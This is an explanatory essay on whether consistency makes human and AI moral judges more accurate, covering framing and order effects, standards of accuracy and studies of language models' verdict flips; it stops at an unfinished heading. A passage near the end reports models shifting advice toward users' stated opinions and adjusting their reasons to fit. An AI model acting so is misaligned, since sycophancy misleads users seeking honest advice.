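# Does greater consistency make a moral judge more accurate?

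## What do consistency and accuracy mean for a moral judge?

A moral judge is any person, institution or AI model that gives verdicts on what is right, wrong or permissible, such as a parent settling a quarrel, a hospital ethics committee or a chatbot answering a question about a friend's behaviour. A judge is consistent to the extent that its verdicts agree with one another, and accurate to the extent that they are right. People are often inconsistent. Their verdict on an act can change with morally irrelevant factors: the day, the wording of the case or the order in which they hear the facts. A computer program need not have this weakness. Whether that means a machine could judge better than a person depends on what "consistent" and "better" mean, since both words have several meanings.

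### Proposals for an artificial moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* that people often fall short of principles they already hold. For example, someone who cares about recycling may throw a cup into the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. Similarly, most people think needless quarantine is wrong, yet outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while nobody enforced quarantines for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

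Giubilini and Savulescu's remedy is software that takes the user's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and works out which option best meets the criteria. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In Firth's theory, to call an act right is, roughly, to say that such an observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all the facts in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. For the software, they use "consistent" in a narrow sense, meaning that it gives the same advice whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the kind of request are the same.

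They promise something narrower than "better moral judgment". Each piece of advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so it brings the user closer to her own standards, within a few built-in limits such as a bar on advice to kill or steal. They do not claim that computers do better than people in every circumstance. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a later version, a language model trained on a person's own writings and other personal data, which would follow that person's values as they shift. Such an adviser ought to change its verdicts over time, so even its supporters do not want it to be consistent in every case.

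*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) argues more directly from inconsistency. It begins with a transplant surgeon who is woken at three in the morning and has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. Tiredness is one of several sources of error. Another is that people judge the same act differently on different days and when it is framed differently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to survey people on which features of patients should and should not count, build cases in which those features conflict, and train a model on the choices people make. They would then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and partiality. For instance, where wording changes people's verdicts, the model would predict what they would say if they had seen both wordings. The surgeon could compare her own verdict with the prediction, which would give her reason to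 be more confident if they agree and to think again if they don't.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect this to reduce moral mistakes, by which they mean mistakes that people would themselves recognise as the product of ignorance or bias. They say they do not aim to tell people "what is really and truly moral or immoral".

*Rage against the authority machines* accepts that language models may be better informed than people about morally relevant facts and free of the same biases, but argues against deferring to them because a person who only adopts a verdict does not improve as a moral agent. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a different objection, that the idea of a consistent and impartial adviser assumes stable, universal principles, when moral values depend on context and change.

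### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose Maria promised to look after Tom's dog for a weekend so he could go to a wedding. On Friday evening she cancelled to take a well-paid shift a colleague had offered her, and Tom paid 90 euros for a kennel. He thinks she owes him the money, but she thinks she owes him only an apology. They take the dispute to a judge.

*Test-retest stability* means giving the same verdict when the same question is asked again. A judge lacks it if, after hearing the same account in the same words, they say on Monday that Maria must pay and on Thursday that she need not. *Invariance* means giving the same verdict when only a morally irrelevant feature changes, such as whether Tom or Maria speaks first, or whether the account says "cancelled" or "went back on her word". A reversal caused by describing the same facts differently is a framing effect, and one caused by the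 sequence is an order effect. *Coherence* means that a set of judgments and principles fit together, without contradictions and with some mutual support. A judge who holds that anyone who breaks a promise for profit must cover the cost, but lets Maria off, is incoherent unless some further difference explains the exception.

A judge can have one kind of consistency without the others. A program that always returns the same output for the same input is stable, but it may still clear Maria whenever the account reads "cancelled" and condemn her whenever it reads "went back on her word". Another judge may tell Maria to pay every day, however the account is worded, while holding that nobody ever owes money over a broken favour. That judge is stable and invariant but incoherent. A judge who is strict on Monday and lenient on Thursday can be coherent without being stable, if the principles and the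 verdict fit together on each day.

Language models have shown such a split. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes a 2024 experiment by Nunes and colleagues on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since superseded. The models filled in one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. Their answers within each questionnaire were about as consistent as people's. But the values a model endorsed accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in its verdicts on cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

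Measuring the kinds of consistency separately takes some care. A judge might tell Maria to pay seven times out of ten, whatever the wording. Any two of the judge's verdicts would then differ 42 per cent of the time. An experimenter who changes the wording between two askings and counts the reversals will wrongly attribute them all to the wording, unless she has also asked the identical question twice.

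Invariance also depends on a moral assumption, because someone has to decide which features are irrelevant. Wording is easy to classify as irrelevant. In the kidney surveys, nearly everyone agreed that race, religion and wealth should not count, but people disagreed about a patient's criminal record and number of dependants. People could similarly disagree about whether it matters that Maria was short of money that month, so a judge who changes the verdict on learning this may be inconsistent or may be responding to a relevant fact.

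Researchers do not always distinguish between these kinds of consistency. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) define moral consistency as keeping non-contradictory values across different types of situation, which is coherence. They acknowledge that they measure only invariance under paraphrase. They had a language model rewrite each moral question in five ways, collected eleven models' answers, obtained a written "rule of thumb" behind each answer, and scored how similar the rules were. This procedure does not require knowing the correct answers.

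### Four standards of accuracy

Accuracy requires correct answers, or at least an account of what would make an answer correct. Four such accounts are in use, and whether a more consistent judge is more accurate depends on the account used.

**Independent moral facts.** According to moral realism, there is a fact about whether Maria owes the money, and it would hold even if everybody thought otherwise. A judge who has said both "pay" and "need not pay" about the same facts has therefore been wrong at least once. But becoming consistent doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the judge could do so by always giving the wrong answer. Whether consistent judges are right more often in practice is a separate question, and nobody has an answer key to settle it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that talk of artificial moral experts assumes that moral expertise exists and that engineers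 can put it into machines, and that these assumptions still need to be examined in light of metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and how anyone could know them.

**Ideal reflection.** The correct verdict may instead be the one the judge would reach after ideal reflection, with all the facts, no distorting influences and enough time to bring principles and particular judgments into agreement, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Coherence is then part of what makes a verdict correct, so the definition partly settles whether coherence helps. But a judge can still become more coherent and less accurate by dropping a judgment that fuller reflection would have kept. Coherence is also not enough on its own, because the reflection must be informed and impartial.

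Some theorists hold that the disapproval of ideal observers constitutes wrongness, while others hold only that it is evidence of wrongness. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw this distinction and need only the second, weaker claim. On that claim, ideal observers could be mistaken, and accurate judgments must still match independent facts.

If reflection starts from the judge's own values, two judges may reach different conclusions and both count as correct. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises this problem for advisers that apply the user's own principles. Such advisers, it argues, risk becoming echo chambers and can't help if the principles are bad to begin with. Giubilini and Savulescu's built-in limits partly address this, but the limits come from a panel of moral experts and the ground rules of liberal societies, so they rely on a standard outside the user's own reflection.

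**Considered human verdicts.** The most practical course is to compare the judge with people who have thought about the case calmly and know the relevant facts, but choosing those people is difficult. In one comparison, crowd workers rated ethical advice from an AI model and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University quoted in Scientific American, objected that he saw no reason to think the average of casual ratings was more reliable than an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time.

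Pooling verdicts creates a second difficulty, even when the people are careful. Suppose three neighbours agree that Maria owes the money if, and only if, she made a firm promise and had no good excuse. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks she promised but had a good excuse. Carla thinks the shift was not a good excuse but that Maria never made a firm promise. In three separate two-to-one votes, they find that she promised, that she had no good excuse, and that she owes nothing. These majority verdicts are incoherent even though each neighbour's own verdicts are coherent. A fully coherent judge must therefore disagree with the panel on at least one question, so becoming more coherent could lower a judge's score. Becoming more invariant could also lower it if the panel's verdicts change with the wording.

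**An adopted rule or law.** Suppose, finally, that Maria and Tom belong to a dog-sitting circle whose members have agreed that anyone who cancels within two days pays the replacement cost. The correct verdict is the one the rule gives. Consistency comes closest to accuracy here, because a clear rule gives the same result in like cases, so a judge who wavers must sometimes be misapplying it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes AI's advantage here as "procedural rather than substantive". On this account, AI does not decide whether forced labour is wrong, but it enforces an agreed rule against it more evenly than people with conflicting interests do. A consistent judge may still misread the rule in the same way every time. The rule may also be unjust, and a verdict that follows it would still count as correct under this standard.

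### Bias and noise

Once a standard is in place, a judge's errors take two forms, noise and bias, and most judges have some of each. Noise is the scatter in verdicts that should be identical, and bias is the distance from the average verdict to the correct one. If the correct answer is that Maria owes Tom 60 of the 90 euros, a judge who says 30 on one day, 90 on another and 60 on a third has noise but no bias, because the verdicts average 60. A judge who says 20 every time has no noise but a bias of 40 euros.

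Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use "bias" for prejudice, favouritism and other influences that should not affect a judgment. In the target picture, however, bias is systematic error from any cause, including an honest but mistaken principle. A prejudice that came and went with the judge's mood would be partly noise.

From behind a target, you can see the scatter of the shots but not their bias, because the bullseye is hidden. In the same way, Bonagiri and colleagues could score consistency without any correct answers. Greater consistency brings the shots closer together, but their centre may stay where it was or move. MINT Lab's review describes a case of tight groups of shots centred on different points. In 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 personal disputes from an internet forum where readers vote on who behaved badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement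 and 0 is chance, GPT-4 agreed with itself at 0.85 and Claude at 0.89. Agreement between different models ranged from 0.34 down to −0.64, which is far worse than chance. If each dispute has a single right answer, some of the most consistent models were consistently wrong about many of them.

Failures of invariance can produce either scatter or bias. If a judge hears each case in many wordings, framing effects scatter the verdicts. If the judge always hears the same wording, those effects push every verdict in the same direction, which is bias. Incoherence doesn't show up in verdicts on a single case, since it lies in how verdicts on different cases and principles relate.

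### How tests of AI models define a right answer

Researchers who test AI models seldom say which of the four standards they are using. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assess verdicts. In 52 of them (75 per cent), researchers compare the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' votes or expert judgment. In 28 (41 per cent), they check consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries. In only 10 (15 per cent), they check whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds, regardless of the reference answer. Some papers use more than one of these methods.

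In most of this literature, "accurate" means "agrees with the people the researchers chose". This is the standard of human verdicts, often without the requirement that those verdicts be carefully considered. A single label can also involve a lot of interpretation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that MORABLES, a test built on fables, scores each fable against one reference moral.

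Snoswell and colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken except in extreme cases. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, and that there is no neutral way to turn a group's disagreement into a single truth. Pooled verdicts can also contradict one another, as the three neighbours' did. They want researchers to look instead for what people expect of one another in a pluralistic society, and they list four marks of a reasonable agent: its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable. They include consistency because it makes an agent predictable and so easier to cooperate with, not because it brings the agent nearer to the truth.

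The proposal loosens the idea of accuracy but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and a judge can be consistently outside it. It does allow comparisons between judges without an answer key. In his 2026 post *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar writes that current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. He measures moral competence by the ability to recognise and understand reasons, rather than by whether answers are objectively right. A sceptic who believes in independent moral facts could accept all his claims about reasoning and still ask how often the verdicts are true.

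## How inconsistent are the moral verdicts of people and of language models?

Psychologists usually measure inconsistency by describing one case in two ways and comparing the answers. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent. Another group read the same options in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first. Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because the wording changes only whether the outcome sounds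 good or bad.

### How far wording moves people

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles on such effects, which reported 146 experiments on 49,564 people. Most of the experiments compared two groups that each saw a different wording. The average effect in these was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average answers differed by half the typical spread of individual answers. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion about evenly, this corresponds to roughly 60 per cent saying yes under one wording and 40 per cent under the other.

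That figure is probably too high. Small experiments with weak effects were scarce among the published results, and suspiciously many results were just past the threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected weak results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until their results were significant. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical results, enough to make the distribution symmetrical. The average then fell to d = 0.22, or roughly 54 per cent against 46. The effect is small, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (0.16 to 0.28) is well above zero.

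The average also depends heavily on one puzzle, the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from variants with a different catastrophe or a different number of lives. The average effect was 0.55 for the original and 0.53 for the variants, but 0.46 for everything except the original, so the remaining 36 effects must have been weaker on average. The disease problem asks people which programme they favour, which is not quite the same as asking which is morally right. Some philosophers also doubt that the two wordings are equivalent, since a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to leave open what happens to the other 400. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection has to be argued case by case, and that a framing effect still shows unreliability wherever the wordings are equivalent.

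### From groups to individual judges

A difference between two groups doesn't directly measure how often a single judge would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton (2016) tried to estimate this in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, a reply to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting argument. She accepted that an intuition is unreliable if the frame is sufficiently likely to have determined it, and asked how likely that is.

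In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants judged the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton subtracted one figure from the other and concluded that a participant picked at random had a 22 per cent chance of answering differently in the other order, and so a 78 per cent chance of answering the same. She did this for every study she could find that asked for a moral judgment and reported usable percentages, which excluded the disease problem. Among the statistically significant effects, the chance of giving the same answer ranged from 60 to 96 per cent and averaged 80 per cent. She thought that was probably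 good enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone produces a reason against it.

McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups is not the probability that a given person would change their verdict, because some people may move against the trend and cancel out the changes of others. If the order made one person in ten switch from "worse" to "the same" and another one in ten switch the other way, the groups would show no difference, although a fifth of people had changed their verdict. In the car experiment, anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent of participants could have changed. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore the most stability that her data allow. On the other hand, she left out the comparisons that showed no significant effect, and many of the studies used dilemmas that philosophers had designed to be difficult. Both make people look less stable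 than they may be on ordinary questions.

To learn how many individuals change their verdicts, researchers have to show the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot give an accurate estimate on their own. They tested four types of framing effect by comparing each participant's own responses, and conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with this design, with an average effect of d = 0.67. This figure is not comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups because the two calculations divide by different measures of spread.

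A 20 per cent chance that framing changes a verdict could mean that framing sways everyone a fifth of the time, or that it sways a fifth of people every time and the rest never. Demaree-Cotton suspects that the truth is somewhere in between. Framing may also change how firmly a person holds a verdict without reversing it. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this alone is a problem for moral philosophers who use intuitions as evidence.

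### Order effects in philosophers

Training in ethics did not consistently protect people from such effects in a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. They gave the same dilemmas in different orders to non-academics, academics in other fields, philosophers and people with a doctorate in ethics. The percentages here come from Demaree-Cotton's survey. One pair of cases compared taking away a person's oxygen with failing to give it. When the case of taking came first, 17 per cent of philosophers judged the two equally good or bad, and when the case of failing to give came first, 29 per cent did. The gap was 12 percentage points for philosophers, 16 for both groups of non-philosophers and 9 for the ethicists, whose gap was not statistically significant. On a similar pair involving a vest, the gap was 11 points for non-academics, 13 for philosophers, 19 for other academics and 21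 for the ethicists.

Later in the questionnaire, participants answered questions about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62 per cent endorsed it if they had begun with the side-effect cases and 46 per cent if they had begun with the cases of killing as a means. Among people outside universities, the gap was 7 points in the opposite direction. Respondents who began with the side-effect cases were also more likely to see a moral difference between the cases themselves, so the philosophers may have been adjusting the principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. If so, their training made their answers more coherent but no less dependent on order.

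The order in which people read moral cases affects some verdicts more than others. In one version of the trolley problem, turning a runaway trolley onto another track saves five people but kills one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent found turning the trolley acceptable when they read that version first, but only 78 per cent did when they read it after the footbridge version. Verdicts on the footbridge case hardly changed with order (46 against 48 per cent). Demaree-Cotton suggests that framing effects may shrink or vanish on everyday issues about which people hold firm views, though she notes that researchers still need to confirm this.

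### What people do about their own inconsistency

People can also notice that two of their verdicts conflict and revise one of them. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports how often they do. After two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 participants, 1,313 people in the main experiment rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them a second time. In the second round, one group again saw the cases one at a time, and another saw both members of each pair on one screen. A third group saw the pairs together after being shown their first answers and asked whether those answers were consistent.

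In the first round, 62 per cent of the pairs received different ratings. This counts even one-step differences, so it overstates how often people reversed themselves. The average difference was about one step per pair. In the second round, people fully removed 46 per cent of the inconsistencies, reduced others, left 30 per cent unchanged and made 7 per cent worse. On average, people who saw the cases separately reduced their total inconsistency by 23 per cent, and people who saw them together reduced it by 38 per cent. With the prompt, the reduction was 48 per cent, but the difference from 38 per cent was not statistically significant. People who admitted that their answers were inconsistent reduced the inconsistency more than others, though some fixed it without admitting it and others admitted it without changing their answers.

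These changes are unlikely to be random. If people's answers had only varied by chance, some pairs would have moved closer together and others further apart, leaving the average gap about the same. But the average gap shrank, even in the group that saw the cases one at a time. Some participants may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, though, especially when both cases were on one screen.

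People also notice inconsistency more readily in others' moral judgments than in their own, as two online experiments with 814 and 1,623 British participants found. The gap did not depend on whether participants expected to answer for their assessments, and only a small part of it came from how long they spent on the task. This is one reason to have a second judge, human or machine, check a first judge's verdicts for consistency.

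### Repeating and rewording questions for language models

Experimenters can ask a language model the same question many times without the model remembering its earlier answers, so they can first measure test-retest stability and then see how much more the verdicts vary when the wording changes. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from early 2025, taken from the same forum of personal disputes as their earlier study. Four models, all since superseded, could assign fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that they lacked enough information. Each model judged each original post three times, and its majority verdict served as the reference.

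Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Some versions had small edits, such as a missing sentence, a different time of day or an irrelevant extra detail. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. A third group added a persuasive line, such as a claim that everybody the narrator had asked was on their side. Two reviewers read 100 rewritten posts and agreed that the central conflict was intact in every one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict, on a sample that included 100 unmodified posts. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, except in the first column, which gives the percentage of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree.

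| Model | Identical runs disagree | Small edits | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system message | No set verdict format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

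Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits (7.5 per cent) as largely within the models' ordinary variation between runs, which slightly understates it. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post nine times out of ten, three runs will fail to agree 27 per cent of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority of three only about 12 per cent of the time. The flip rates compare a single new run with the majority, so they should be judged against a figure between a third and two-thirds of the first column, or about 3 to 6 per cent for the four models together. By that measure small edits do change some verdicts, though few.

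Changing the point of view alters verdicts far more than scatter can explain. Some of the 24.3 per cent may be a sensible response to who is telling the story. A reader may reasonably suspect that a party to the conflict is slanting it, while the same facts in the third person read more like a neutral report. Still, a person who wants advice will often get a different verdict on the same facts by describing the conflict as if it had happened to someone else.

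The persuasion cues flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts, but these flips are harder to interpret, since a narrator who admits "this isn't the first time" has added evidence. Telling the models that other people blamed the narrator increased blame by 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

Changing the format of the question had the largest effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message, where a developer normally sets up the model, flipped 22.5 per cent. Letting the models give free-form advice instead of choosing from a set list of verdicts flipped 55 per cent. Some of that figure is measurement error, because another model had to sort the advice into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample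 of 100 replies agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time. The models also blamed the narrator in 9.2 per cent of cases when they gave free-form advice, compared with 38.2 per cent when they had to choose a verdict.

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 per cent of posts, the highest rate of the four models, but moving its instructions changed 39 per cent of its verdicts. A developer who tested it only by repeating the same question would have missed this inconsistency.

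Even four models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, flipped 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in the tests of question format. The models were least consistent on disputed cases. Verdicts that both parties or neither were at fault flipped far more often than the verdict that the other party was at fault. Similarly, in the trolley studies, people's opinions about the footbridge were much steadier than their opinions about turning the trolley.

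Newer models seem to handle simple rewording well, but the evidence is limited. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning off or at minimal effort and again with it on. In both modes, every model gave matching yes-or-no verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Madur also wrote the scenarios himself and had no panel of ethicists check them. The test of repetition, which used 100 scenarios, is somewhat stronger. Across three runs of each configuration, the verdict varied on between zero and seven scenarios. In a separate set of ten scenarios, Madur changed only features such as the nationality, race or age of the people involved. With reasoning off or at minimal effort, DeepSeek-V3.1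 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten and GPT-5.5 on two. With reasoning on, each was inconsistent on one.

### Removing an order effect by pooling

Language models are also affected by the order of the options, but an operator can remove this effect in a way that a human judge cannot. Suppose a model is given Tom's and Maria's accounts of the cancelled dog-sitting. Its verdict is that Maria must pay in 80 per cent of runs when Tom's account comes first, and in 40 per cent when hers does. A person who has already heard Tom cannot go back and hear Maria first, but a model can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one. The operator can always ask in both orders and average the results, which gives 60 per cent. The majority verdict is then that Maria must pay, whichever party submits their account first, because the program makes the same two queries either way.

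For a dispute between two people, two queries are enough to cover both orders. Three options have six possible orders, five have 120, and seven have 5,040. Beyond a few options, the operator has to use a random sample of orders, which brings back a little scatter.

The average is not necessarily the verdict the model would give if order had no influence. If speaking first adds 20 points to either party's side, the average cancels the advantage exactly, but if it helps Tom more than it helps Maria, some of his advantage remains. The average can also hide how much the verdict depends on order. If a model answers "pay" 95 per cent of the time in one order and 10 per cent in the other, the average is 52.5 per cent and the pooled verdict is "pay", even though the model's answer depends almost entirely on the order. The operator should therefore report both figures along with the average.

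Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example of what pooling can hide. They showed five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, pairs of wrongs, each described in one sentence, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of wrongs of decreasing severity. With the models' reasoning modes off, they measured the probability that each model would answer "1" or "2", so they did not need repeated runs.

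The study tested whether a ranking of moral principles could represent each model's choices. This requires the choices to be transitive, so a model that judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disrespect should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. The five models, six severity levels and two orders gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model followed some ranking at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking that the model followed at least 90 per cent of the time, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

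Reversing the order of the two options in every pair changed the ranking, or changed where the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even two neighbouring principles trading places counted as a different ranking, but some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to second-last when the order was reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all twelve sets for each model, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, similar to most people's ranking in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any of their separate sets. Pooling made the three neighbours' coherent verdicts on Tom and Maria incoherent, but here it produced a coherent ranking from sets of choices that did not share one.

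This is a warning about pooling in general, but it doesn't show that pooling over order alone is misleading. The pooled ranking also averaged over severity, and a judge may have good reason to rank wrongs differently at different levels of severity. The physical-care examples were also rated as more severe than the loyalty examples at every level, so the ranking may partly reflect severity rather than principle. An operator who pools only over order, for one fixed question, avoids both problems, but the average still hides whether the two orders disagreed.

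Coherence across different questions is harder to measure than agreement between two orders. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to reason within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, about three questions on the same situation. With help from another model and human annotators, they translated the answers into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the school and the scenario. The three questions posed slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences between answers may be legitimate, and larger models may do better.

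### Conversations that unfold over several turns

Pooling works when the operator has all the material before asking for a verdict, but in a conversation the user decides what to mention and when. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). They used 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer, half about everyday life and half about risky decisions an AI agent might face, each with one reason for acting and one against. The simulated user gave the reasons in either order, in one message or two. In some conversations the user also stated a view, mentioned the weather or introduced a new and relevant fact. Another model scored each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample,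 its scores matched human raters' exactly 86 per cent of the time.

None of the four models met all of the researchers' criteria, but they ignored the remarks about the weather, and in the everyday dilemmas they changed their advice when the user raised a relevant new fact. When the two reasons arrived in one message, their order made no significant difference on average. When they arrived in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came last. Depending on the model, changing the order switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, and putting the reasons in one message rather than two did so in 10 to 24 per cent.

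Some of those reversals may be random variation. Tennant and colleagues set the models to minimise randomness but did not repeat the conversations, so they cannot say how often the same conversation would have produced different advice. The tendency to favour the latest reason is a more reliable result, because random variation alone would not push all four models in the same direction.

Both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro also moved towards the user's own opinion, by an average of 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale, but by as much as 75 per cent in some cases. This tendency to side with the user is a form of sycophancy. The models also changed their stated reasons to fit, for instance by offering arguments that would let the user act with a clear conscience. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift towards the user. However, it was also the least responsive to relevant new facts, and in the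 dilemmas about AI agents it hardly moved when a new fact favoured acting, so it may resist pressure partly because it also resists arguments.

### Which human inconsistencies models have shed

Most of the human and model figures cannot be compared directly. Demaree-Cotton's 20 per cent is a net difference between two groups of people, while the models' flip rates count every verdict that changed in either direction. The human experiment in which 62 per cent of pairs received different ratings used a six-point scale, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models chose among five verdicts. Their small edits also don't test the choice between "saved" and "die" that dominates the human research, so the low rate of flips from those edits is not evidence that models are free of valence framing effects. The influences that act on each kind of judge can still be compared.

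Fatigue does not make a language model's verdicts inconsistent. In a fresh conversation, a model also cannot be influenced by the case it judged before, as the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested were. When the models in Madur's test were asked the identical question again, they gave the same verdict on at least 93 of 100 scenarios. If a model's verdict still depends on the order of two options, an operator can remove the effect by asking the question in both orders.

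Language models' verdicts still change with how a case is presented, including who tells the story, which reason comes last in a conversation and, for some models, what the user hopes to hear. Their verdicts can also depend on which part of the input holds the instructions, a weakness with no close human counterpart. These influences can push verdicts in the same direction every time, so a model can repeat its answers almost perfectly even when many of them depend on how the question was put.

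## When does removing inconsistency reduce error?

Suppose that Tom and Maria's dispute over the kennel bill has a right answer, whether it comes from an independent moral fact, ideal reflection or the rules of the dog-sitting circle. Suppose also that this answer does not depend on the wording of the question. A judge who says "pay" when the account reads "went back on her word" and "need not pay" when it reads "cancelled" has then made exactly one mistake. Making the two verdicts agree may remove that mistake or add another.

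### Counting errors from contradictions

After the repair, both verdicts are right or both are wrong. If the person making the repair picks the right verdict with probability q, the expected number of right verdicts is 2q, compared with one before the repair. The repair therefore helps on average only if q is more than one half, and choosing by coin toss makes no difference on average.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper on language models, calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a "rescue" and a change from right to wrong a "regression." The change in overall accuracy depends only on the number of rescues minus the number of regressions. In the paper's tests on competition mathematics, methods with similar gains in accuracy differed in how many regressions they caused.

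Contradictions also limit how accurate or inaccurate a judge can be. Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes, each in two wordings, and reverses the verdict in 20 of them. In each of those 20 pairs, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Accuracy is therefore 90 per cent if the other 80 pairs are all right, and 10 per cent if they are all wrong. If the judge reverses the verdict in only two disputes, the possible range widens to between 1 and 99 per cent. Reducing contradictions raises the maximum possible accuracy and lowers the minimum by the same amount.

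When more than two verdicts are possible, two contradictory verdicts can both be wrong. For example, a judge who blames only Maria under one wording of a case and both parties under another is wrong both times if neither party was at fault.

Incoherence among different judgments is harder to repair than a reversal. The three neighbours' majority verdicts on Maria's promise, her excuse and her debt together contradicted a rule that all three neighbours accepted. If that rule is correct, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and changing any one of them restores coherence. If exactly one is wrong, changing it leaves no errors, but changing either of the others leaves two. Someone who chose at random would correct the mistake a third of the time, and the expected number of errors would rise from one to one and a third.

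### Verdicts that come in amounts

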